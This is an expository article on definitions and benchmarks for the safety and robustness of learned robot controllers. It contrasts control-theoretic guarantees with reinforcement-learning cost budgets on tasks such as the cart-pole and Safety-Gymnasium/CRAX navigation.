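# Measuring the safety and robustness of learned robot controllers: definitions, benchmarks and why comparison is hard

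## Robot controllers, the two traditions that build them, and the missing benchmark

A robot controller is a rule that turns measurements into motor commands. It runs in a loop, often hundreds of times a second. Sensors measure the robot's position and speed, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the commands follow a fixed schedule regardless of what the robot does. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, uses an oven as the simplest example of a system to control. Bringing the oven to the right temperature with constant heater power requires knowing beforehand how hot it gets at full power and how warm it stays with the heater off. A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heater, so its designer needs to know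 much less about the oven in advance.

Two research communities build controllers for robots. Control engineers traditionally derive a controller from an explicit model, a set of equations describing how the robot moves. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, let a program improve a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. Both groups describe controllers as safe and robust, but they define and measure these properties differently. Someone choosing between a learned controller and a traditional one therefore has no obvious way to compare their scores.

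### Two small robots

Much of the evidence comes from two very simple machines. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, give the equations for both.

The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the usual task is to keep the pole upright. Its state, meaning the numbers that suffice to predict its next movement once the command is known, has four entries: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle $\theta$ from the vertical and its angular velocity. There is one command, a horizontal force $F$ on the cart. Without friction, the pole's angular acceleration is

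$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{m_c+m_p}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_c+m_p}\right)},$$

where $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the masses of cart and pole, $l$ is half the pole's length and $g$ is gravity. With no force on the cart, the term $g\sin\theta$ makes any small tilt grow, so the machine is unstable and falls over if left alone. Pushing the cart in the direction of the tilt brings the pole back. Researchers in both communities have used the cart-pole as a showcase since the mid-1980s.

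The two-dimensional quadrotor is a four-propeller drone that can move only in a vertical plane. Its state has six entries: horizontal position $x$, height $z$, pitch angle $\theta$, and the rate of change of each. The commands are two thrusts, $T_1$ and $T_2$, one from each pair of propellers:

$$\ddot x = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m},\qquad \ddot z = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m} - g,\qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}.$$

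Here $m$ is the drone's mass, $I_{yy}$ its resistance to being turned, and $d$ the effective lever arm of the propellers. The drone has no sideways thruster, so it must tilt to move sideways. Tilting reduces the lift that holds it up, so a controller cannot treat sideways and vertical motion separately.

Each machine has two possible tasks. In stabilisation, the controller must bring the robot to a resting point and hold it there. In trajectory tracking, it must make the robot follow a moving target, such as one that traces a circle in the air. Both tasks also have constraints. The cart may not leave a stretch of track, the drone may not cross a line in space, and the motors cannot exceed a certain thrust. An episode is one run from a starting state, and it ends after a set number of steps or, in the classic cart-pole, as soon as the pole leans past a threshold.

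### The problem that both communities share

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reviewed work from both sides and wrote the shared problem down in one notation. It has three parts. The first is the dynamics,

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

which say how the state $x$ at step $k$, the command $u$ and some random noise $w$ together produce the next state. Then there is an objective, added up over an episode of $N$ steps,

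$$J = l_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l_k(x_k,u_k),$$

in which $l_k$ charges for each step and $l_N$ for the final state. Last come the constraints, each in the form $c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0$. For a cart that must stay within one metre of the centre, two such functions would do: the position minus one, and minus the position minus one. The review also counts stability as a safety requirement, and it allows constraints of different strictness, from guaranteed to merely encouraged. The task is to find the controller that makes $J$ as small as possible while respecting the constraints.

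Any of the three parts may be partly unknown. Brunke and colleagues split each into a nominal part, which the designer knows beforehand, and a remainder that can only be learned from data. The known part of the dynamics is the nominal model. Suppose a delivery drone's nominal model overstates the drone's mass by half. To hover, the controller would command one and a half times the thrust needed, and by the equations above the drone would accelerate upwards at half of $g$. Feedback can correct the error once the drone has begun to rise, but a drone just below a ceiling may hit it first.

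In their formulation, Brunke and colleagues assume that the controller can measure the state directly, though with some noise. They leave out the problem of estimating the state from cameras or other indirect sensors, which real robots also have to solve.

### Model first, or trial first

Control engineers start from a model. They write the dynamics as a deterministic function plus a disturbance, then prove properties of the closed loop, often with a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity, like energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increases while the controller runs. If such a function exists, a robot that starts near the target stays near it. If the quantity strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the robot also converges to the target. The proof applies only to a robot that satisfies its assumptions. In robust control, for example, the designer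 specifies a bounded set of disturbances and model errors in advance, and the guarantee covers only that set.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the method as optimal control with unknown dynamics and presents it as a kind of game. The researcher picks a controller, runs it for $L$ steps in a simulator or on a robot, and uses the resulting states and rewards to pick a better one. Repeating this for $m$ episodes takes $mL$ samples. The aim is a high expected reward from few samples, but Recht points out that this still leaves it ambiguous which algorithm is best. One may be the quickest to reach a passing score, while another reaches the highest score with a fixed number of samples.

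The two ways of writing the dynamics lead to different measurements. Control engineers treat the disturbance separately, so they can bound it and assume the worst case within that bound. Reinforcement learning researchers usually fold it into a probability distribution over next states and take the average. The worst case and the average can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders.

Different research habits have widened the gap between the two fields. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces both back to dynamic programming, a technique for solving decision problems backwards from the end, and describes how they diverged. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a controller can fail millions of times without damage, and its researchers judge success mainly by scores on standard tasks. Control researchers, whose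 field developed around physical plants that break when a controller fails, expect a contribution to come with a mathematical guarantee and rank stability above optimality. In 2018, Recht called the two communities "practically disjoint". Vernade and colleagues see them converging, as control engineers adopt learned components and reinforcement learning researchers take up safety, but still thought a tutorial was needed to explain each field to the other.

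Four methods recur in the comparisons between them.

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) assumes that the dynamics are linear and that the objective is a sum of squares. Under those assumptions, the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which a designer can compute in advance. Vernade and colleagues show that the remaining value of $J$ under this controller is a Lyapunov function, so one calculation gives both the best controller and a proof that it is stable. The cart-pole and the two-dimensional quadrotor are nonlinear, so engineers use a linear approximation around the target, and the proof holds only near the target.

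Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to compute a short sequence of commands, applies the first, then measures again and computes a new sequence. MPC is attractive because constraints go directly into the calculation. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a cart heading for a wall at 1 metre per second with brakes that can slow it by 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs 0.25 metres to stop, so if only 0.15 metres remain before the safety boundary, no command will keep it inside, however often the controller replans. The controller has to plan far enough ahead to start braking in time, and its model of the brakes has to be accurate.

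Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains a neural network that maps the state to a probability distribution over commands. The algorithm runs episodes using commands drawn from this distribution, then updates the network to make commands that turned out better than expected more likely. It limits how far the network can change in one update. PPO needs no equations of motion. After training, computing a command takes one pass through the network, whereas MPC must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Yuan and colleagues note that standard PPO has no built-in way to account for constraints and guarantees neither constraint satisfaction nor robustness.

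Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the commands of an expert, such as a human pilot or a slower controller. It needs no reward because success in training means matching the demonstrations. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) reports that researchers use imitation learning for fast drone flight, both on its own and to give reinforcement learning a head start. It also reports that controllers trained by reinforcement learning have beaten expert human pilots in drone races, so the evidence for learned controllers is not limited to toy problems.

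### The trouble with the word "cost"

Much of the vocabulary differs only on the surface, and Lee provides a translation table. Its main entries, with the sense of each, are these:

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| controller, feedback law | policy | rule from measurements to commands |
| control, input | action | motor command |
| dynamics with disturbance | transition probabilities | how the robot moves |
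| accumulated cost, to be kept low | return, to be made high | score for a whole episode |

The last row looks like a mere change of sign, and often it is. Yuan and colleagues define one score for both camps, the quadratic

$$J^Q = \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}}),$$

where "ref" marks the target state and command, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of straying from each. The reward is then $-J^Q$. But they also offer the traditional cart-pole reward of one point for every step in which the pole stays within the angle threshold. A pole that sways from side to side for the whole episode without crossing the threshold earns full marks by that count and does badly on $J^Q$. Controllers trained or designed for different objectives are solving different problems, even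 on the same cart.

"Cost" causes worse confusion, because it has a second meaning. In control theory cost is $J$ itself, the thing to minimise. In safe reinforcement learning, cost is a charge for breaking a constraint, which researchers add up separately from the reward and try to keep below a limit $d$ on average:

$$J_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\right] \le d.$$

Brunke and colleagues write for both control engineers and safe reinforcement learning researchers, so they need both senses of "cost" and use the terms "cost function" and "constraint cost". A control engineer who read that a new controller halves the cost would think it tracks its target better or uses less effort, while a safe reinforcement learning researcher would expect fewer or milder violations. A controller can do both or only one of these. Using "objective" for the first sense and "safety cost"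 for the second avoids the confusion.

### The diagnosis of 2021 and 2022

A benchmark is meant to settle such questions with a fixed task, fixed conditions, a measure, and a protocol that sets the number of runs, their starting states, and the amount of training and tuning beforehand. On the cart-pole, the task might be to hold the pole up for ten seconds from a hundred specified starting positions, with a given amount of sensor noise, and the measure the number of runs in which the cart leaves its stretch of track. Yuan and colleagues use a standard from Jonathan How's 2015 editorial in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, that a good test problem should be hard enough to expose weaknesses in a design and simple enough for people to understand the comparison.

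A 2021 review by Brunke and colleagues found little shared benchmarking, although publications on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens to more than a thousand in a few years. The review sorted methods from both fields into three families by how they seek safety. Papers that improve a model-based controller by learning the unknown part of the dynamics relied heavily on abstract numerical examples. Those that encourage safety within reinforcement learning mostly used simulators, often with a physics engine, though grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a board, were also common. Work on certifying learned controllers was also mostly simulated, but it had the largest share of experiments on real robots. Success in one of these settings is weak evidence of success in the others. The review also noted that many simulated environments, even physics-based ones, did not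 represent existing robots; they were often deterministic and left out variations in the surroundings.

The results were also hard to check, because only a minority of the published work came with code. Reinforcement learning researchers shared code more often, but their results often depended on careful tuning of the algorithm's settings, so the code alone did not ensure that others could reproduce them. El Mabsout added in 2022 that controllers trained on the same reward can behave very differently, and described research on proving learned controllers safe or stable as "in its infancy".

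Yuan and colleagues concluded that the field needed quantitative benchmarks for the safety and robustness of all types of controllers. Existing suites for safe reinforcement learning included constraints but did not supply the equations of motion in a form that a model-based method could use, so anyone who wanted to test an LQR or MPC controller on them first had to write the model. Their suite, safe-control-gym, provides the equations along with the simulator.

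Brunke and colleagues listed as an open problem which benchmarks, metrics and practices allow a fair comparison between algorithms that rest on different assumptions. Access to the equations does not settle this harder question. An MPC controller may start with a nearly correct model and need no training, while PPO may start with no model and train for hours in a simulator that contains the correct one. PPO does not use the equations even if both methods are given them, and without them MPC cannot run until somebody has estimated a model from data. "Fixed conditions" therefore has to cover the information each method has before the test begins, and in 2021 the two communities had no agreed way of measuring that.

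## What counts as safe: guarantee, probability or average

Two researchers can disagree about whether the same controller on the same robot is safe, because one asks whether the robot can ever break a limit and the other asks how often it does so on average. Brunke and colleagues sort such definitions of safety into three levels of strictness. They use the notation of the shared problem, in which each constraint $j$ is a function $c^j$ that should not exceed zero, and $k$ counts the steps of an episode.

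### Three levels of safety

At level III, the strictest, every constraint holds at every step:

$$c^j_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } j.$$

This is a hard constraint. A drone satisfies it only if it never crosses the forbidden line, whatever noise $w_k$ it meets.

At level II, each constraint holds at each step with at least a chosen probability $p^j$:

$$\Pr\left(c^j_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\right)\ge p^j\quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } j.$$

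This is a chance constraint. Setting $p^j=1$ gives the hard constraint back.

At level I, the design discourages constraint violations but does not rule them out. The designer can let the controller exceed limit $j$ by some amount $\epsilon_j\ge 0$, so that $c^j_k\le\epsilon_j$, and add a penalty to the objective that is zero only when every $\epsilon_j$ is zero. A controller that minimises the sum will break a limit whenever doing so improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can use the bound $J_c\le d$ from safe reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the cost budget. Brunke and colleagues use the constraint function $c^j$ itself as the safety cost. That function is negative while the robot is well within its limits, so, taken literally, steps well within the limits could cancel out a violation. Safe reinforcement learning researchers normally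 use only costs that are zero or positive. The examples below use the simplest such cost, which is 1 for a step on which the robot breaks a limit and 0 otherwise.

One robot can have constraints at several levels. Limits on motor commands are typically hard, while limits on the robot's state may be soft.

Although safety penalties are easy to add, their weights are hard to choose. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. Ordinary PPO with a penalty for breaking the limit did about as well on both safety and performance as their own method, which handles the constraint explicitly, but only with a suitable penalty weight. The right weight varied greatly between tasks, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. In a drone task,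 raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

### The constrained Markov decision process

An explicit budget is an alternative to tuning the penalty by hand. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, commands, rewards and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and command. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost and a budget. The problem is then to find the controller $\pi$ that solves

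$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^k r_k\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^k C_k\right]\le d,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward and $C_k$ the safety cost at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later steps count for less.

According to the benchmark paper *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), this bound on expected total cost is the most widely adopted definition in safe reinforcement learning. *CRAX* counts a controller as safe when its average safety cost per episode, here undiscounted, stays below 25.

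The definition is popular partly because it suits standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expected safety cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. For any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, a standard algorithm can therefore maximise $r_k-\lambda C_k$ as its reward. Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ automatically during training, raising it while the controller is over budget.

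### What an average leaves out

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step that breaks a safety limit adds 1 to the safety cost, and the budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. Controller A breaks the limit on 25 steps of every episode. Controller B breaks it on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and never in the other 39. Both average exactly 25 and so meet the budget, but 97.5% of B's episodes are free of violations and none of A's are. If the limit is a motor temperature and each violation shortens the motor's life a little, the two may be equally bad. If the limit is the edge of a table and a single violation ends the run, B is far better.

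*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) makes a similar comparison using a toy problem. Going left earns one point of reward and does one point of damage, and going right stops both from accumulating. If damage may never exceed 5, the best controller goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 points of damage. If only the expected damage may not exceed 5, the best controller goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5, but about one episode in six has none and about one in three has more than 5.

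Average safety cost and the share of episodes without any violation can also rank trained controllers in opposite orders. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports both measures for eleven methods, all aiming for zero cost. On a task in which a simulated car has to stay within bounds, the established method TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 18, with 81% of episodes clean (free of violations), while CPPO-PID had an average cost of 27, with 91% clean. Under an average-cost budget of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian would pass and CPPO-PID would fail, although CPPO-PID had more clean episodes. The costs varied too much between seeds, with standard deviations of 33 and 55, to tell which method is safer. On a navigation task with less variation, TRPO-Lagrangian and the paper's proposed method had nearly equal average costs, 17 and 18, but 79% and 68% clean episodes.

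### A probability per step and a probability per episode

A probability can be just as ambiguous as an average. The chance constraint of Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately. Suppose that a controller satisfies it with $p=0.99$, and that an episode has 500 steps. Mestres and colleagues used episodes of this length for their humanoid, which receives 50 commands a second for ten seconds. If the steps were independent, the probability of a clean episode would be

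$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. A controller that is "99% safe" at each step would break a limit in almost every ten-second run.

Real steps are not independent. A robot that is too close to a wall will usually still be too close a fiftieth of a second later, so violations tend to come in runs. The per-step probability alone barely constrains the share of episodes that are free of violations. If one episode in 100 is unsafe at every step and the rest have no violations, each step is 99% safe and 99% of episodes are violation-free. If every 500-step episode contains five unsafe steps, each step is still 99% safe, but no episode is violation-free.

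Dependence between steps also makes the true risk hard to calculate. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, compared common ways of estimating the risk that a robot following a planned path hits something. For a path with a true collision probability of about 1%, checked at roughly a hundred points, treating the points as independent gave an estimate of about 20%, and adding up the separate probabilities gave about 23%. Checking more points makes both estimates worse, because neighbouring points repeat much of the same risk. The sum tends to infinity and the estimate that assumes independence tends to 1, however safe the path is. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes the same limit for the estimate that assumes independence. Janson and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating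 whole runs and estimating the share that end in a collision, which accounts for the dependence.

A per-step probability therefore means little unless it comes with the length of the step. At 500 commands a second, the humanoid's ten seconds would contain 5,000 steps instead of 500, and the same 99% would describe a different level of risk. A whole-episode constraint, which researchers call a joint chance constraint, avoids this:

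$$\Pr\left(c^j_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\ \text{ for all } k \text{ and } j\right)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable share of episodes with at least one violation. A designer who doesn't know how violations at different steps depend on each other can still meet this target by using Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the per-step probabilities. For 99% of 500-step episodes to be free of violations, it is enough that each step is safe with probability 99.998%. This requirement is stricter than necessary when violations come in runs.

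### Which definitions imply which

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven ways to write a safety constraint in reinforcement learning. In the table, $\xi$ is a limit the designer chooses, and "almost surely" means with probability 1.

| What the designer limits | Condition |
|---|---|
| expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k C_k\right]\le\xi$ |
| expected time in unsafe states | the same, with $C_k=1$ in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere |
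| probability of ever being unsafe | $\Pr(\text{some } x_k \text{ is unsafe})\le\xi$ |
| expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[C_k]\le\xi_k$ for all $k$ |
| total cost, almost surely | $\Pr\left(\sum_k\gamma^k C_k\le\xi\right)=1$ |
| cost at each step, almost surely | $\Pr(C_k\le\xi)=1$ for all $k$ |
| the same, with a limit that changes over time | $\Pr(C_k\le\xi_k)=1$ for all $k$ |

Time in unsafe states is a special case of total cost, and a fixed limit at each step is a special case of a changing one. A controller whose total cost almost surely stays below a limit also has an average total cost below it, but a controller that meets the limit on average can still exceed it on some runs, as the toy problem showed.

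Other relations depend on tracking the remaining budget. A limit on the total becomes a rule that no step may use more than what remains, so a controller that has used 10 of a budget of 25 may use at most 15 on its next step. *Saute RL* (2022) turns this rule into a method for the almost-sure version by adding the remaining budget to the state that the controller sees. Wachi and colleagues use the same accounting to translate a limit on the expected total into limits on the expected cost of each step. The designer cannot set these limits as fixed numbers before choosing the controller, because the expected remaining budget depends on how the controller has behaved so far.

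The link between an average and a probability matters most for comparing scores. If a budget limits a robot to an expected $\delta$ steps per episode in unsafe states, without discounting, then by Boole's inequality the probability of any violation in an episode is at most $\delta$. A budget of 0.01 therefore ensures that an episode has at least a 99% probability of being free of violations. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can never exceed 1.

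A low probability of violation does not imply a low average cost. Controller B breaks the limit in only 2.5% of episodes but has an average cost of 25, a thousand times the budget that would guarantee that percentage. Using such a small budget to keep episodes free of violations may therefore rule out good controllers. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds on how much the trade-off between safety and performance improves when the constraint is on the probability that the whole episode is safe instead of on the cumulative cost.

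Discounting weakens the link further, because later violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues prove how much weaker the guarantee becomes. In a 500-step episode with $\gamma=0.99$, a violation on the last step counts about 1/150 as much as one on the first. Even if the designer scales the budget down to match the discount, the proven guarantee is that about 70% of episodes will be without a violation, instead of the intended 99%. Cutting the budget by a further factor of about 30 restores the 99% but makes the controller more cautious.

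Researchers still train on averages even when they want a probability. One reason, given in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), is that transition probabilities in reinforcement learning can only be evaluated through experience, whereas a designer who knows them can constrain them directly, for instance with MPC. The paper therefore rewrites chance constraints as cumulative costs, then tightens them enough to preserve the intended probability up to a chosen time. Mestres and colleagues extended their method to whole-episode probabilities, but found that training on them directly tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. They used a cumulative cost in their experiments instead.

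When the budget is zero, a limit on the average cost is equivalent to a guarantee, because safety costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to apply standard algorithms to hard constraints, but none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks.

### Limits not yet broken and limits still avoidable

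All these definitions depend on whether the robot has broken a limit. They can miss the earlier moment when breaking one becomes unavoidable, as it does for Lee's cart once it is too close to the wall to stop. A robot that moves at $v=2$ metres per second and can brake at $a=2$ metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2a)=1$ metre to stop. At 0.8 metres from a wall, it has broken no limit but can no longer avoid the crash. Under full braking it hits the wall about 0.55 seconds later, still moving at about 0.9 metres per second. A controller that issues 50 commands a second would take 27 more steps with no safety cost before the impact. If the episode ended during that half-second, it would count as clean.

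A sounder test is whether the robot can still stay safe. For this robot, the states from which it can are those in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/(2a)$. As long as it brakes in time, it never has to leave this set. Control engineers call such a set invariant. Brunke and colleagues define the robust version, which allows for noise and errors in the model. A set of states $\Omega$ is a robust invariant set if every state in it satisfies the constraints and if

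$$\text{for every } x\in\Omega \text{ there is a command } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,w)\in\Omega \text{ for every } w\in\mathbb{D}.$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ is the disturbance set, the range of noise and model errors the designer allows for, and $u$ must be a command the motors can carry out. A robot that starts inside the invariant set can stay there forever, whereas a hard constraint over an episode applies only until the episode ends.

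The size of the invariant set depends on $\mathbb{D}$. If worn brakes might deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second could need 1.33 metres to stop. At that speed, a robot 1.2 metres from the wall is inside the set if the designer assumes good brakes and outside it if the designer allows for worn ones. Two engineers can therefore agree on everything the robot has done and still disagree about whether it is safe.

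A controller can also be unsafe when the robot is inside the set, because being inside means only that a suitable command exists, and a badly trained controller may choose another. Brunke and colleagues review several ways to compute such sets and to correct a learned controller's commands so that the robot stays inside.

Checking each command against a budget prevents unsafe actions only to the extent that the safety cost anticipates danger. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a controller can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a layer that compares each command's safety cost with a threshold based on the remaining budget and time. But if the safety cost registers only contact with the wall, every command at 0.8 metres has a cost of zero and passes the check.

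### Safety during training and after it

A controller that learns by trial and error may violate many safety limits before it becomes safe. Whether these violations count depends on where they happen. Wagner and colleagues consider only the finished controller, because they assume that training takes place in simulation or under controlled conditions, where mistakes do no harm. That assumption is reasonable if the robot stops learning before it leaves the simulator, but not if it learns on real hardware.

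Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm they survey guarantees safety during training, after training converges, or both. They record neither guarantee for several of the best-known methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. Most of the algorithms that require the safety limit to hold at every step with probability 1 have both. Methods that learn only from previously recorded data are safe during training because the robot does not move.

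"Safe during training" has more than one meaning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraints to hold with probability 1 even while the controller is learning, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning is safe if every controller selected for execution has an expected safety cost of at most $d$. Individual runs may exceed $d$, and the guarantee itself holds only with high probability. If each step that breaks a limit has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 25, a robot could break its limits on 250,000 steps over 10,000 episodes and still meet this definition.

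### Staying within limits and settling down

Brunke and colleagues count stability among the safety constraints, but a controller can be stable without staying within safe limits, and vice versa. In El Mabsout's oven example, the temperature must never reach 400°F, which might damage internal components, and must eventually settle at the desired 200°F, which is a form of stability. An oven that swings between 150°F and 350°F forever stays below the limit but never settles, so a benchmark that counts only violations would give it a perfect score. An oven that overshoots to 420°F before settling at 200°F is stable, even though it breaks the limit.

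Some robots must be stable to stay within their limits. El Mabsout's other example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance to stay upright. If its controller is unstable, the tilt error grows until the vehicle may fall and injure its rider.

Engineers can use temporal logic, a formal language for describing when events happen, to write requirements that fall between a strict limit and eventual convergence. One of El Mabsout's formulas allows the oven to exceed 400°F if the temperature drops below that limit within one second and then stays below it for ten seconds. A hard constraint would treat the brief excursion as a failure, while a cost budget would count the time above the limit but not require a prompt recovery.

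### Why the communities choose differently

Control engineers prefer guarantees not only because failures can damage hardware, but also because their machines may work close to people and a proof can cover situations that nobody has tested. Most of the model-based methods that Brunke and colleagues review therefore aim for level II or III, while methods that encourage safety within reinforcement learning typically reach level I.

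Reinforcement learning researchers object that the assumptions behind such guarantees are often hard to meet. Much of the classical theory of robust control, for example, applies only to linear systems. Guarding against the worst case also tends to make a controller perform poorly. If the designer of the braking robot assumes very weak brakes, the robot will crawl towards every wall, but if the assumed brakes are stronger than the real ones, the guarantee no longer covers the real robot. Some models of noise make a hard guarantee impossible. Janson and colleagues, for instance, use Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so every path in their model has some chance of a collision and safety can only be defined as a probability.

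Reinforcement learning researchers prefer averages because they can estimate them by running episodes, without a model of the robot. An average is also the right measure for some constraints. Wagner and colleagues mention battery use and wear, where an occasional excess does little harm. Tomilin and colleagues add that an explicit constraint lets the algorithm find the balance between reward and safety, so a designer doesn't have to build it into the reward by hand.

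Control researchers object that an average over many episodes guarantees nothing about the next one, and that nobody has stated the conditions under which the average will hold. Some reinforcement learning researchers agree. Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive budget turns part of the problem into a setting to be tuned. To test this, they raised the budget of the established methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the controllers used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

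## How reinforcement learning benchmarks score safety

A benchmark for safe reinforcement learning fixes the simulated robots, the tasks and the events that add to the safety cost, but researchers turn those events into a score in many ways. The same set of trained controllers can rank first by one score and much lower by another.

### The main test suites

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei published Safety Gym in 2019, and its navigation tasks became a common reference. In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, which adds safety constraints to robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine and is now the most widely used suite of its kind. GUARD (2024) offered a wider choice of robots, tasks and constraints. In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX, which adapts some of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks, adds four new ones and runs entirely on graphics processors.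 At its peak, it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

In Point Goal, a typical task, a small round robot moves around an arena, earning reward for approaching a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal reappears somewhere else. Some hazards are solid, and others are zones that the robot can drive through for a penalty. In one recorded episode, a controller trained with plain PPO drove straight through the zones and reached 33 goals, while one trained with a safety constraint drove around most of them and reached 31.

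CRAX has eight tasks:

| Task | Robot and aim | What adds to the safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | point robot, reach goals | touching a solid hazard or entering a hazard zone |
| Push | point robot, push a block to a goal | the same, for the robot but not the block |
| Circle | point robot, circle at a set radius | leaving the permitted area or entering a hazard |
| Velocity | humanoid, move forward | exceeding a speed limit |
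| Height | humanoid, move forward | rising above a height limit, as if under a low ceiling |
| Lift | six-legged robot, walk forward | putting a forbidden foot on the floor |
| Pathway | two-legged walker, move forward | stepping into a hazard, or falling |
| Reach | two-jointed arm, reach a target | any part of the arm entering a hazard |

Each task has three levels of difficulty. On Velocity, for example, the humanoid's speed limit falls from 1.41 metres per second at level 1 to 0.71 at level 3. On Lift, the robot must keep two feet off the floor at level 1 and four at level 3.

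### What a budget of 25 allows

CRAX's budget, which limits the average safety cost to 25 per episode, is a convention. Tomilin and colleagues do not derive it from the damage a robot could tolerate, and *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses the same number for nine quite different Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

The same budget is stricter when episodes are longer. Suppose each unsafe step uses 1 unit of the budget. On Reach, an episode lasts 200 steps of 0.02 seconds, so the arm may spend half a second of the four-second episode inside a hazard, or 12.5% of its time. On Velocity, the humanoid's episode can last 2,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, so the budget allows less than 0.4 seconds of speeding in 30 seconds, or 1.25%.

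The behaviour a budget allows also depends on how the designer grades violations. The humanoid receives the same penalty however far it exceeds the speed limit. In the Goal task, the penalty in a round hazard zone is highest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge. A robot a tenth of the way from the edge to the centre receives a tenth of the full penalty at each step, so it can stay ten times as long as a robot at the centre for the same total penalty.

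Falling over can help a controller stay within the safety-cost budget. On Velocity, the safety cost depends only on speed, and the humanoid's episode ends when its torso drops too low, so a humanoid that falls in the first second has little time to exceed the speed limit. Pathway prevents this by adding a safety cost for falling.

Changing the budget changes how a method trades safety against reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each budget, but its reward fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35.

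### Four ways to count the same violations

Suppose a researcher runs a trained controller for $M$ episodes and records the safety cost $C_{i,k}$ at step $k$ of episode $i$. Several scores are possible:

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_k C_{i,k}$ |
| share of episodes with any violation | episodes with at least one violation, divided by $M$ |
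| violations per second | number of violations, divided by total running time in seconds |
| share of time in violation | unsafe steps, divided by all steps |

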